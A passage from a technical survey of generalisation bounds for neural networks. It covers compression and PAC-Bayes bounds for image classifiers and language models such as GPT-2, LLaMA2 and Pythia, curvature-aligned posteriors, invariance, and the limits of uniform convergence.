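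| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 | 94.6 | 50.7 | 99.9 |

On ImageNet the file shrank to 46 KB, but the bound was still about 94 per cent. The MNIST bound is roughly half the 21.65 per cent that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained with a data-free prior. The CIFAR-10 bound dates from 2022, so the 73.8 per cent bound that García-Pérez and colleagues published in 2025 was not the first non-vacuous one for CIFAR-10 with a data-free prior.

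On CIFAR-10, the main problem is now training error rather than file size. A 1.2 KB file would give a bound of about 13 per cent if the network fitted its 50,000 training images perfectly. The reported bound is 58.2 per cent, which implies, by kl inversion, that the compressed network misclassified about a third of them. More dimensions would improve the fit but lengthen the file, and the reported bound is the best compromise that Lotfi and colleagues found.

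Taking θ₀ from a network trained on ImageNet eased this conflict and lowered the CIFAR-10 bound to 35.1 per cent. The file size hardly changed, at 1.0 KB, so nearly all the improvement came from a better fit. This starting point is a legitimate prior because it does not depend on the CIFAR-10 training set, but the bound does not explain what the network learned from ImageNet.

#### Network size, symmetry and random batches

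Lotfi and colleagues also used the bounds to compare designs. When they widened a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the file grew, but much more slowly than the number of weights. The bound was lowest for a network with slightly more weights than training images, although larger networks tend to have lower test errors. Larger networks did better on a different measure, which adds the size of the network's file to the bits needed to recover the training labels with the network's help. The labels alone take 20.3 KB, and the best network reduced the total to 8.6 KB.

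Built-in symmetry shortened a network's description when the symmetry matched the data. One network's architecture was designed to account for eight rotations of an image. A second network had no such symmetry but about the same number of weights, 1.45 million. On 12,000 rotated digits, the symmetric network was more compressible and had a smaller generalisation bound. On ordinary upright MNIST digits, its advantage disappeared.

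The bounds also bear on whether generalisation depends on the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. On MNIST, the bound was 11.6 per cent after training on small random batches and 11.2 per cent after training on all the data at every step. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network than the one in the table, the bounds were 74.7 and 75.3 per cent respectively. Evidently, a network does not need to be trained on random batches to be compressible.

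### Language models with documents as examples

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to that token. A model that guesses uniformly among V tokens has a loss of log₂ V. For GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, this loss is 15.62 bits, so any higher bound is vacuous.

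Two assumptions of the standard bound fail here. The loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. The tokens in a text also depend on one another. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, dealt with the unlimited loss by mixing the model's predictions with uniform guessing:

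p = (1 − α)·p_model + α/V.

Every token then has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss cannot exceed log₂(V/α). With α = 0.01, the maximum loss is 22.3 bits, and the mixing adds at most 0.015 bits to the loss on any token. The margin in the bound is proportional to Δ, the range of the loss. A larger α narrows this range but raises the training loss. The analyst can tune α after training by adding the bits needed to record its value to the description length.

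To deal with dependence, they treated whole documents as the examples and assumed these were independent. That leaves far fewer examples than tokens, so the model's file has to be very small. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch with SubLoRA, which writes the change to each selected weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices (a technique known as LoRA) and confines the entries of those matrices to a random subspace. The table gives results in bits per token for the version with 124 million weights.

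| Training method | Bound | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

SubLoRA gave the first non-vacuous bound for a language model, but the resulting model often wrote ungrammatical sentences, and its loss on new text was more than twice that of the ordinary model, whose bound was vacuous. Lotfi and colleagues report that bounds improved with model size, which they take as evidence against the idea that larger models merely memorise more. The improvement was slight, from 12.12 bits at 124 million weights to 12.01 at 849 million, though they tuned the larger models less thoroughly.

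### Tokens as examples

A training set contains many more tokens than documents. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) count each token as an example without assuming that tokens are independent. For a fixed model, they consider the difference between two losses at each position in the text. One is the average loss over all possible next tokens, weighted by their true probabilities given the preceding text. The other is the loss on the token that did come next.

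Whatever the preceding text, this difference is zero on average. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale difference sequence. A gambler's winnings in a fair game are another example, even if the gambler bases each stake on earlier results. Azuma's inequality limits the sum of such differences almost exactly as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent ones. Sharing the permitted failure probability among models according to the prior then gives a margin of

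Δ·√((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ))/(2m)),

where m is the number of tokens.

This guarantee is narrower than an ordinary generalisation bound because it does not cover new contexts. It limits the average loss if the next token in each context of the training text were drawn again. A model still could not meet it by memorising the text alone, because many contexts allow several continuations, especially at the start of a sentence. Lotfi and colleagues used the language model LLaMA2-7B as a stand-in for the true source of text and confirmed that next-token distributions are spread out.

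They also estimated the redrawn loss for four sizes of GPT-2 and found correlations of 97.9 and 99.1 per cent with two measures of performance on other tasks. With only four models of increasing size, almost any quantity that improves with size would correlate strongly with these measures. The correlations were also calculated for the loss that the bound limits, not for the bound itself.

With so many more examples, drastic compression was no longer necessary. Lotfi and colleagues took publicly available models and only quantised their weights, to 2 bits each for LLaMA2. They computed the GPT-2 bounds on a text collection of 9 billion tokens and the LLaMA2 bounds on one of 1.2 trillion.

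| Model | Weights | Bound (bits per token) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 8.50 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 13 billion | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The bound rises with size within each family, although the larger models predict text better. In a rough calculation, seven billion weights at 2 bits each amount to 9.7 billion nats. With 1.2 trillion tokens and α = 0.1, which makes Δ about 18 bits, the margin is 1.2 bits per token. For 70 billion weights the margin is 3.6 bits, and this increase is greater than the improvement in fit.

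Lotfi and colleagues tested whether such a bound could certify only simple word statistics by computing it for Markov chains, which predict the next token from a table of counts for the last few tokens. The best chain used one preceding token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. Longer contexts required larger tables, which raised the bound to 15.3 bits for two tokens and 22.4 for four. GPT-2 models limited to two and four tokens of context had bounds of 9.0 and 7.9 bits, so the bound certifies more than tables of counts can capture. But extending GPT-2's context from 4 tokens to 1,024 lowered the bound only to 7.6 bits, so the bound certifies little of what the model gains from long passages.

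### Models trained with the best use of computing power

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied language models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. They replaced Azuma's inequality with one that accounts for how much the loss varies. This tightens the bound in much the same way as replacing the square-root form with the kl form, because large errors in the average are less likely when the loss varies little.

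Let N be the number of weights, D the number of tokens and b the number of bits per weight. Apart from a negligible confidence term, the complexity per token is C = b·N·log 2/D. In nats per token, the loss of the quantised and smoothed model is at most

(training loss of the original model) + C·log V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + (increase in training loss from quantisation).

Here Σ measures the variation in the loss, and √(2C) is the loss added by mixing in uniform guesses. With 3 bits per weight, 20 tokens per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, C is 0.104. Taking Σ as 0.3 and the loss added by quantisation as 0.1, the terms after the training loss are 1.13, 0.10, 0.46 and 0.10, which total about 1.8 nats. Azuma's inequality alone would give a margin of about 3 nats with α = 0.1. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the new bound is nearly twice the training loss but well below the vacuous level of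 10.8 nats given by random guessing.

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of models with public training data and checkpoints, at 4 bits per weight. The bound improved with scale, partly because larger models had a lower training loss. The margin above the training loss also shrank, but only because Σ and the loss added by quantisation fell. The two largest terms in that margin depend on C, which stays constant when the numbers of tokens and weights grow together. The largest model, with 12 billion weights, did not quantise properly, so they left it out.

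To argue that C itself should fall, they also estimated a model's information content from the length of a hypothetical message that sends the training text to someone with an identical untrained model. The sender encodes each token using the current model's probabilities, and both sides then train on that token. At the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained model, and the message's total length is the sum of the losses during training. Subtracting the length of the text when encoded with the final model gives an estimate of the information in the model alone.

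For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights, so the information per token fell as the models grew. The estimate was larger than the simple count of bits at every size tested, but the fitted curves cross at 20 to 30 billion weights. It is also not a guaranteed upper bound, because it subtracts the length of one particular encoding of the text. If a shorter encoding exists, the model contains more information than estimated. The conclusion that C falls with scale is therefore less secure than the bounds based on quantisation.

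### Whether the compression is found or imposed

One objection is that these short descriptions belong to networks that researchers forced to be simple. Ordinary training does not confine a network to a 1,000-dimensional subspace. The compressed networks also perform much worse, as the held-out losses for GPT-2 show. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, object that a tight bound for an altered network need not imply anything about the original, and they propose a bound that needs no alteration.

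Part of the reply is that researchers can make a network's file short, but they can't ensure that the compressed network still fits the data. Zhou and colleagues prove that a learning method that overfits must, on average, produce networks with long descriptions, because the networks have to store information about particular training examples. They also trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with varying shares of random labels. They could remove half the weights from every version with almost no loss of training accuracy. When they removed more, training accuracy fell faster in the versions with more random labels, which suggests that how far a network can be compressed depends partly on what it has learned.

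Lotfi and colleagues give a more direct answer in their work on tokens. They quantised GPT-2 and LLaMA2 only after training, without changing the training, and the quantised models still write good text. But these bounds are much weaker evidence of simplicity. The files still grow in proportion to the number of weights, and the bounds are low mainly because there are so many tokens. By the rough calculation above, LLaMA2-7B at a standard 16 bits per weight would have a margin of about 3.3 bits, so its bound would be far from vacuous even without compression.

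The evidence does not show that ordinary training produces networks that can be described in a few thousand bits. The image networks have files that small, but only after a special form of training that lowers their accuracy. The language models had ordinary training, but their files run to billions of bits.

### Wilson's case against the mystery

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025), a co-author of most of the compression bounds above, draws on these bounds to argue that a model can be flexible enough to fit anything and still prefer simple solutions when they suffice. This is Wilson's reply to the many researchers who find it puzzling that networks able to fit random labels still generalise. One example is a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty that increases with the power of each term. It fits a straight line when the data lie on one and uses the higher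 powers only when they are needed to fit the data. In tests on three problems with varying amounts of data, it did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15.

A prior can express the same kind of preference by favouring simple networks without excluding complicated ones. Wilson points out that such bounds are decades old and that anyone can compute one by training a network, measuring its training loss and file size, and putting both into the formula. Wilson thinks understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation.

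The argument refutes the claim that flexibility alone makes generalisation inexplicable. It explains the effect of network size less well. Wilson holds that larger networks can be more strongly biased towards simplicity, but in the CIFAR-10 experiments the bound worsened once the network had many more weights than training images. The bounds also do not explain why trained networks have short descriptions. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of training curves gives evidence that a model contains little information, but does not explain why.

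## The view that the structure of the data does the work

Trained networks may have short descriptions because the data they learn from are highly ordered. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, for example, and a shoe turned on its side is still a shoe. Most of the bounds described so far reflect this structure only through the trained weights. On this view, a bound that used this structure directly would avoid much of the KL divergence.

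### Flat minima and free directions

If training ends in a flat minimum, the posterior can be broad, because adding a lot of noise to the weights there raises the loss only slightly. The eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, are directions in weight space, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. In directions where the curvature is close to zero, the weights can move a long way with almost no effect on the loss.

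Ordered data create free directions of this kind. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness x. A neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ on these pixels receives (w₁ + w₂)·x from them, so raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount does not change this input. The direction is free only because of the data, since the same change would alter the input if the pixels differed.

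Suppose each weight has a prior with a standard deviation of 1, and the network tolerates noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the direction where both weights rise together. A posterior aligned with the two directions can use a standard deviation of 0.1 in this direction and 1 in the free one. The formula for the volume term then gives 1.81 nats for the first direction and 0 for the second.

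A mean-field posterior cannot do this, because it adds noise to each weight independently, so an increase in one weight is not reliably offset by a decrease in the other. Its best option is noise of 0.1 on both weights, which gives a KL divergence of 3.61 nats. With 100 identical pixels, the KL divergence would still be 1.81 nats for the aligned posterior but would rise to 181 nats for the mean-field one.

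Mean-field noise works well when a free direction involves only one weight. The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, for example, so the weights on them can take any value. Mean-field noise works less well for free directions that come from correlations between pixels, because these combine many weights.

### How much independent noise levels help

Dziugaite and Roy's bound of 16.1 per cent combined a prior centred on the starting weights with separate noise levels, a movable posterior centre and a task with only two classes. Pitas (2019) separated these effects in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, using networks with two hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the original ten classes or with these merged into five or two.

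On MNIST, moving the prior's centre from zero to the starting weights was enough to make the bounds non-vacuous. Optimising a separate noise level for each weight then improved them little, if at all. On CIFAR-10, all the bounds were vacuous. Pitas kept the posterior centred on the trained weights throughout, because moving its centre would have meant measuring the flatness of a different minimum.

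The simple posterior in this comparison was hard to beat because it had the same width as the prior, which left only the distance term. Separate noise levels help only if they allow a wider prior that reduces the distance term by more than they add to the volume term.

Pitas also checked whether the optimiser explained the loose bounds. If the loss is quadratic around the minimum, a formula gives the best noise levels directly. These improved the MNIST bounds by 5 to 10 per cent, so the optimiser had not found the best ones. Choosing the prior's variances from the training data as well gave another 5 to 10 per cent, but made the guarantee invalid. Even then, the bounds were far from tight on MNIST and vacuous on CIFAR-10.

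The last experiment allowed the weights entering the same neuron to vary together. The noise followed the correlations between the inputs to that neuron's layer, which are pixels in the first layer. For networks with medium to low training error, this improved the MNIST bounds by 4 to 8 per cent, even compared with the invalid mean-field version. The gain is modest, but this posterior still treats different neurons as independent.

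These percentages are somewhat uncertain because Pitas estimated most training errors from 1,000 draws of the weights. With that many draws, a strict guarantee needs an allowance of about 6 percentage points. Pitas regards this as a technicality because the estimates stabilised after far fewer draws.

### From correlated inputs to a flat loss

Real inputs are rarely perfectly correlated, so some directions are freer than others. The input correlation matrix contains the average product of every pair of inputs, and its eigenvalues measure how much the data vary along each direction. For two pixels, each with a mean square of 1, and a correlation of 0.98 between them, the eigenvalues are 1.98 for their shared brightness and 0.02 for the difference between them. In a linear model with squared error, the eigenvalues are also the curvatures of the loss, up to a constant factor.

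Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, examined these eigenvalues for standard classification data. The eigenvalues dropped sharply at first, and the many small ones that followed were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over many orders of magnitude. The Hessian of a trained network showed the same pattern, as did the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to changes in its weights. Yang and colleagues call this pattern "sloppy", a term from work on models in physics and biology.

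The theory explains only part of this resemblance. In *The Hidden Geometry of Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, Mao (2025) proves that the total curvature is at most a multiple of the inputs' total mean square. The multiple contains the product of squared spectral norms found in norm-based bounds, and Mao acknowledges that the limit appears very loose for trained networks. The limit also applies only to the sum of the eigenvalues, not to how fast they decay.

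A second result bounds the individual eigenvalues layer by layer. If a layer's inputs are sloppy, an approximation to the curvature for that layer's weights is sloppy too. Extending this beyond the first layer requires showing that sloppy data also make the inputs to later layers sloppy. Mao observed this in every network tested but gave theoretical arguments only for two special cases, a kernel method and a network of infinite width.

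Experiments with artificial data support a causal link between the structure of the inputs and generalisation. The inputs had 200 coordinates, and the variance of the i-th was proportional to exp(−ci), with the total variance held roughly constant. At c = 0.001 the largest variance is only 1.2 times the smallest, while at c = 0.1 it is more than 400 million times as large. A random "teacher" network labelled 50,000 examples, and "student" networks learned to fit the labels perfectly. The students generalised poorly when the variances decayed slowly and much better when they decayed quickly. A student with 10 hidden neurons did about as well on inputs with very fast decay as one with 500 did on inputs with slower decay.

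The curvature depends on both the images and what the network has to learn about them. When Mao trained on the same MNIST images with some labels randomised, the largest eigenvalues of a closely related matrix grew, and the eigenvalues decayed more slowly.

### A posterior aligned with the curvature

Yang and colleagues used this pattern to choose a posterior without a lengthy numerical search. Let the prior have variance 1/ε in every direction, and let κ be the curvature of the loss along an eigenvector of the Hessian. They minimise the average training loss plus KL(Q‖P)/(2(n − 1)), treating the loss as quadratic. The best posterior variance in that direction is then

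1/(2(n − 1)·κ + ε).

This has the same form as the noise Yi and colleagues derived, but it uses the measured curvature instead of a limit that must hold for every input.

At the threshold curvature, κ = ε/(2(n − 1)), the posterior has half the prior's variance. In a direction with 99 times this curvature, the posterior's standard deviation is a tenth of the prior's, which adds 1.81 nats to the divergence, as in the example with two pixels. A direction with a hundredth of the threshold curvature adds only 0.000025 nats, so 40,000 such directions together add 1 nat.

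Yang and colleagues call the number of directions above the threshold the effective dimension. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 600 neurons and about 800,000 weights, it was 2,429, or 0.3 per cent of the weights. *Learning Capacity* (2023) likewise interprets the effective dimension as the number of weight combinations that the training data strongly constrain. It depends on the prior's width and the amount of data as well as on the network. With enough examples, every direction with any curvature is above the threshold.

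#### The resulting bounds

On Dziugaite and Roy's two-class MNIST task, the formula gave a bound of 32 per cent for a network with one hidden layer of 600 neurons. The randomised network's test error was about 8.9 per cent. Yang and colleagues describe the 32 per cent bound as the only non-vacuous bound for deep networks calculated analytically. It is about twice the bound that Dziugaite and Roy found by numerical optimisation. They used a mean-field posterior but let its centre move, so aligning the formula's posterior with the curvature did not make up for keeping its centre fixed.

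Figures in Mao's thesis imply a divergence of at most about 7,700 nats for the network with two hidden layers. The volume term accounts for at most 3,460 of these, which is very little for 800,000 weights. The other 4,260 come from the distance between the trained weights and the starting point, which aligning the posterior does not reduce. With these figures, kl inversion would give a bound of about 20 per cent if the quadratic approximation holds.

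Mao also gives a simpler expression, the training loss plus KL(Q‖P)/(2(n − 1)), and calls it a loose version of the bound. For this network it is about 9 per cent. That figure is not a guarantee, because kl inversion puts roughly twice as much weight on the divergence when training error is low, so the expression is useful only for choosing the posterior.

To reduce the distance term, the prior has to follow the structure of the data. Yang and colleagues observed that training moves the weights mainly along directions to which the predictions are sensitive. A prior that is wide in those directions and narrow in the others therefore makes the distance term smaller. They find the directions with the Fisher information matrix, which depends on the inputs and the network's own predictions but not on the true labels. For MNIST, they computed the matrix on 5,000 images that they had set aside,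 so the prior is independent of the images used for the bound. They report that numerical optimisation with such priors gives accurate bounds.

#### Why training explores few directions

Later work on linear models gives a reason for this pattern of movement. In a linear model with squared error, gradient descent reduces the error along each input direction at a rate proportional to that direction's eigenvalue, so the weights hardly move along directions with tiny eigenvalues before training stops. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) considers eigenvalues that decay with their index i as exp(−ci). After T steps with learning rate α, the variation between runs from different starting points falls off quickly beyond at most log(2Tα)/c directions. With c = 0.1, α = 1 and 10,000 steps, that is about 99 directions, and doubling the number of steps adds only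 about 7.

Measurements on real networks also suggest that training explores few directions. Mao compared the predictions of about 150,000 models with many architectures and training methods, including models saved partway through training. Three dimensions accounted for 76 per cent of a measure of the distances between the models' predictions. But these dimensions describe predictions, so they do not directly reduce a divergence between distributions over weights. The analysis of linear models does not produce a generalisation bound either.

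### Symmetries of the task

Many tasks have symmetries that are known before any data are collected. For example, the order in which a scanner lists the points of a chair does not affect whether it is a chair. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of using these symmetries. Data augmentation trains the network on transformed copies of the examples. Feature averaging runs the network on every transformed version of an input and averages the outputs, so every version gets exactly the same result.

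Averaging turns many different functions into the same one. This usually lowers the KL divergence between posterior and prior, and by the data-processing inequality it cannot raise it. Lyle and colleagues work this out for a linear model with k weights whose inputs may arrive in any order. After averaging over all orders, only the mean of the weights matters. If the posterior has a tenth of the prior's width, the volume term falls from 1.81 nats per weight to 1.81 nats in total. For k = 100, that is a fall from 181 nats to 1.81, the same saving as for 100 identical pixels. The distance term also falls, because only the change in the mean weight counts.

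Data augmentation does not give this reduction, because it leaves the set of possible functions unchanged. Adding three rotated versions of each of 60,000 images also does not raise n to 240,000, because the copies are not independent. Lyle and colleagues prove that the bound still holds when it uses the average training error over the transformed copies, but n remains the number of original images.

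Augmentation may teach a network the symmetry only for the kind of data it was trained on. In one experiment, networks were trained on MNIST digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. As the outputs became more consistent across rotations of digits, they became less consistent across rotations of clothing images from Fashion-MNIST.

#### What invariant architectures gain

For a neural network, the divergence after averaging is hard to compute because the outputs depend on the weights in a complicated way. Lyle and colleagues therefore compared architectures using the ordinary divergence over weights and the method of Dziugaite and Roy. The networks had to recognise ten kinds of household object from sets of points. One architecture, based on PointNet, gave the same output for any order of the points, and another gave the same output only under some reorderings. Errors and bounds are percentages.

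| Architecture | Training error | Test error | KL divergence (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.2 | 65 | 24,957 | 175 |
| Partly invariant | 17.2 | 24.8 | 1,992 | 67 |
| Fully invariant | 24.0 | 24.5 | 944 | 53.3 |

The fully connected network had practically memorised the training set, and no valid bound could have been much below 65 per cent. Comparing the other two networks is more informative, because their test errors were almost equal but full invariance halved the divergence and lowered the bound by about 14 percentage points. The architectures also differ in other ways, and the invariant one takes a maximum over the points instead of an average, so the comparison does not directly measure the effect of averaging.

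Equivariant networks build symmetry into each layer, so that transforming a layer's input transforms its output in a corresponding way. Convolution is the most familiar example, since shifting an image shifts the result. In 2022 Arash Behboodi, Gabriele Cesa and Taco Cohen derived a norm-based PAC-Bayes bound for such networks, which generally tightens as the group of built-in transformations grows.

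A rough calculation shows why sharing weights helps. A fully connected layer that maps a 28 × 28 image to another of the same size has 614,656 weights. At 1.81 nats each, they add about 1.1 million nats to the volume term. A convolution with a single 3 × 3 filter has 9 weights. Each shared weight affects the whole output, so it may tolerate less noise. But even if every weight had to be 28 times more precise, the volume term would be only about 46 nats, because each weight's contribution grows with the logarithm of its precision.

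The saving is available only if the symmetry is real, as the compression experiments with rotated and upright digits showed.

### Easy and hard examples

Some images are much harder to classify than others, and different networks tend to get the same ones wrong. A bound on the error rate treats this variation as a source of uncertainty. The excess-loss methods described earlier remove some of that uncertainty by subtracting the errors of a reference predictor. Felix Biggs and Benjamin Guedj extended the idea in 2023 by subtracting a difficulty score for each example, which need not be the loss of any predictor.

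The true error is then the average of the loss minus the difficulty score, plus the average of the score itself. If the score does not depend on the examples used for the bound, its average is easy to estimate without a KL divergence. Bounding the average of the difference still involves one, but the difference varies less from one example to the next than the loss does. If V is the variance of this difference and K is the complexity term, the margin is roughly √(2VK), plus a smaller term proportional to K.

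If a network misclassifies 10 per cent of images, V is 0.09. With K = 0.02, the main part of the margin is then 6 percentage points. If a good difficulty score reduces V to 0.01, the main part falls to 2 points. With 60,000 examples, estimating the average difficulty adds about 0.3 points to the margin.

This approach reduces how much each nat of KL divergence adds to the bound and leaves the divergence itself unchanged. It helps little when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, because the loss then hardly varies between training examples and kl inversion already exploits that low variance.

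### A prior over data

The most radical proposal puts the prior on the data instead of the network. The vacuous bounds used earlier are baselines that Vashishtha computed for comparison with this method. On MNIST, the method gave bounds of 8.8 to 9.4 per cent for the three convolutional networks of very different sizes, the largest with 4.2 million weights. The bounds were 10.1 and 10.3 per cent for the two fully connected networks and 16.1 per cent for the linear classifier.

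The method starts from a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution whose draws are distributions over examples. Without training data, these draws vary around a uniform distribution over possible inputs. Given n training examples, they put most of their probability on those examples, in random proportions, and a little on synthetic ones. A training algorithm turns a distribution over examples into network weights. Applying it to draws made without the training data gives a prior over weights, and applying it to draws made with the data gives a posterior.

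Vashishtha then divides the space of images into 256 cells and compares the probabilities of the cells before and after seeing the data. The divergence between them has an exact formula that depends on how many training images fall in each cell but not on the network, so the bound does not grow with network size. For all six networks, the bound is the training error plus 8.70 percentage points, which corresponds to a divergence of about 900 nats.

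#### The gap in the proof

The proof involves three divergences: one between distributions over weights, one between distributions over cell probabilities, and the full divergence between the two Dirichlet processes. Both the weights and the cell probabilities are functions of a draw from the process, so the data-processing inequality gives

KL(weights) ≤ KL(full) and KL(cells) ≤ KL(full).

The PAC-Bayes bound needs an upper limit on KL(weights), and the full divergence would provide one. Vashishtha substitutes KL(cells), which would be valid only if KL(weights) were no larger than KL(cells). The two inequalities do not imply this, because they only compare each quantity with the full divergence. In discussing the paper's limitations, Vashishtha acknowledges that the full divergence is the supremum over all partitions into cells, so any single partition can only underestimate it.

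Going back to the full divergence does not repair the proof, because the divergence is infinite here, although Vashishtha states that it is finite. Every draw from the posterior gives some probability to each training image. A draw from the prior puts its probability on points chosen from a uniform distribution, and the chance that any of them exactly matches a given training image is zero. Giving some probability to that image therefore has probability one under the posterior and zero under the prior, which makes the divergence infinite.

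The same problem arises in the formula for cells when the cells shrink. Once each training image has its own cell, halving the prior probability of every occupied cell adds about log 2 nats per image. For 60,000 images, each halving adds about 41,600 nats, and one can repeat it without limit. The figure of 900 nats comes from choosing 256 large cells.

#### A test with random labels

The proof has a gap, and a simple test shows that the result is also false. The cells in the MNIST experiment depend only on the images, so replacing all the digit labels with random ones would not change the number of images in each cell or the penalty of 8.70 points. A large enough network could memorise the random labels and reach a training error near zero. The formula would then give an upper bound of about 9 per cent on the error, but the true error on new images with random labels would be 90 per cent.

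In any valid version of the bound, the divergence would have to be far larger. With no training errors and a true error of 90 per cent, the left-hand side of the kl form is −log 0.1, or 2.30 nats per example. With 60,000 examples, the inequality therefore holds only if the divergence is at least 138,000 nats, about 150 times the value that the formula gives.

Splitting the cells by label would not solve the problem, because the guaranteed error for the memorising network would still be far below its true error. With ten labels there would be 2,560 cells, and the formula gives a penalty of about 35 points for examples spread evenly over them.

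Vashishtha also derives a rate for data that lie on a surface of low dimension d\*. Ignoring constants, the gap would shrink as n^(−1/(d\*+2))·√(log n). The derivation relies on the same faulty step. Even if the rate were correct, it would be about 1.3 for d\* = 10 and n = 60,000 examples, so low dimension alone would not guarantee a useful bound.

The cell formula would be valid for a training method that used only the number of examples in each cell. With the cells from the MNIST experiment, such a method would have no access to the labels, so it could not learn to recognise digits.

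## The view that no bound of this kind can be tight for every task

A valid bound has to be high when the labels are random, and with a data-free prior this affects nearly every labelling. There are 2^60,000 ways to give 60,000 images one of two labels. A prior's probabilities add up to 1, so at most e^1,190 predictors, or about 2^1,717, can each have a prior probability of e^(−1,190) or more, which keeps them within the earlier limit of 1,190 nats. Together they reproduce at most 2^1,717 of the labellings, and a predictor that reproduces any other labelling exceeds the limit.

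This would be harmless if the prior favoured the labellings that people care about. But some researchers argue that the form of the bound causes problems even on easy tasks. They have proved three claims, which are easy to confuse but concern different bounds.

### Bounds that grow while the test error falls

Uniform convergence is the classical approach of using one bound on the gap between true and empirical risk for every predictor in a class. The uniform convergence bound of a class is the smallest ε such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, |R(h) − r(h)| ≤ ε for every h in the class. Norm-based bounds also work this way, using the class of networks whose norms stay below some limit.

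In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter first trained five-layer networks, 1,024 units wide, on between 128 and 32,768 MNIST images, updating the weights after every image. They stopped training when 99 per cent of the images had a margin of at least 10. As the number of training images, n, increased, the test error fell as n^(−0.43), while the norm-based bounds of Neyshabur and colleagues and of Bartlett and colleagues grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Over the whole range, the error fell about 11-fold and the bounds rose about 43-fold. Both bounds have √n in the denominator, but the product of spectral norms in the numerator grew roughly in proportion to n.

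The distance between the trained and starting weights also grew, at least as fast as n^0.4. This also affects ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds, whose distance term per example would fall at most threefold over this range if the tolerated noise stayed the same. A better-centred prior might not help much, because the distance between networks trained on two separate samples from the same starting weights grew similarly.

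The growth depends on how the network is trained. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, but Nagarajan and Kolter regarded the breakdown at batch size 1 as a sign of a fundamental problem. They suspected that uniform convergence itself was the cause, and built examples in which it provably fails.

### A linear classifier with harmless noise

The usual defence of uniform convergence is that the class of predictors was too large. An analyst can shrink it by dropping predictors that training never produces. Nagarajan and Kolter shrink it as far as possible by letting the analyst ignore a collection of training sets with total probability δ and keep only the classifiers that the algorithm learns from the rest.

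Each input in their example has two parts. The signal part is x₁ = 2y·u, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part x₂ has D independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. The algorithm starts with all weights at zero and adds y·x for each training example. It ends with

w₁ = 2n·u and w₂ = the sum of y·x₂ over the training examples.

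The classifier predicts the sign of w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. The signal always contributes 4y, because n·‖u‖² = 1. The noise's contribution depends on whether the example was in the training set. The table gives approximate values for an example with label +1 when D = 1,000n.

| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | correct |
| From the training set | 4 | 32 | correct |
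| From the training set, with x₂ negated | 4 | −32 | wrong |

The noise rarely outweighs the signal on new examples, so the true error is about 0.004 per cent. But the classifier misclassifies every example in the altered training set, where the sign of each x₂ is reversed.

The altered set is as likely to be drawn as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. The analyst cannot exclude all such sets, since every training set is the altered version of another. Whatever the analyst excludes, at least a fraction 1 − 2δ of training sets remain together with their altered versions. Uniform convergence must therefore cover a classifier learned from one set and evaluated on the other, where its error on that other set is 100 per cent and its true error is almost zero. The theorem states that, for δ up to 1/4 and large enough D, the generalisation gap is at most ε but even the tightest uniform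 convergence bound is at least 1 − ε.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a trained network. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points drawn from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label. The network misclassified all the moved points, up to about 65,000 of them, while its test error fell as n^(−0.5). But they report that the effect vanished when the outer sphere had radius 2, and that it weakens when the training set is too large for the network.

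### Which PAC-Bayes bounds the result covers

Uniform convergence fails in the linear example because the true error is much lower than the training error. This failure is harmless, since a guarantee only has to rule out a true error much higher than the training error. Every classifier the analyst keeps has a true error of at most ε, so a one-sided version of uniform convergence would give an excellent bound. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their result would not apply to such a bound, but they know of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided.

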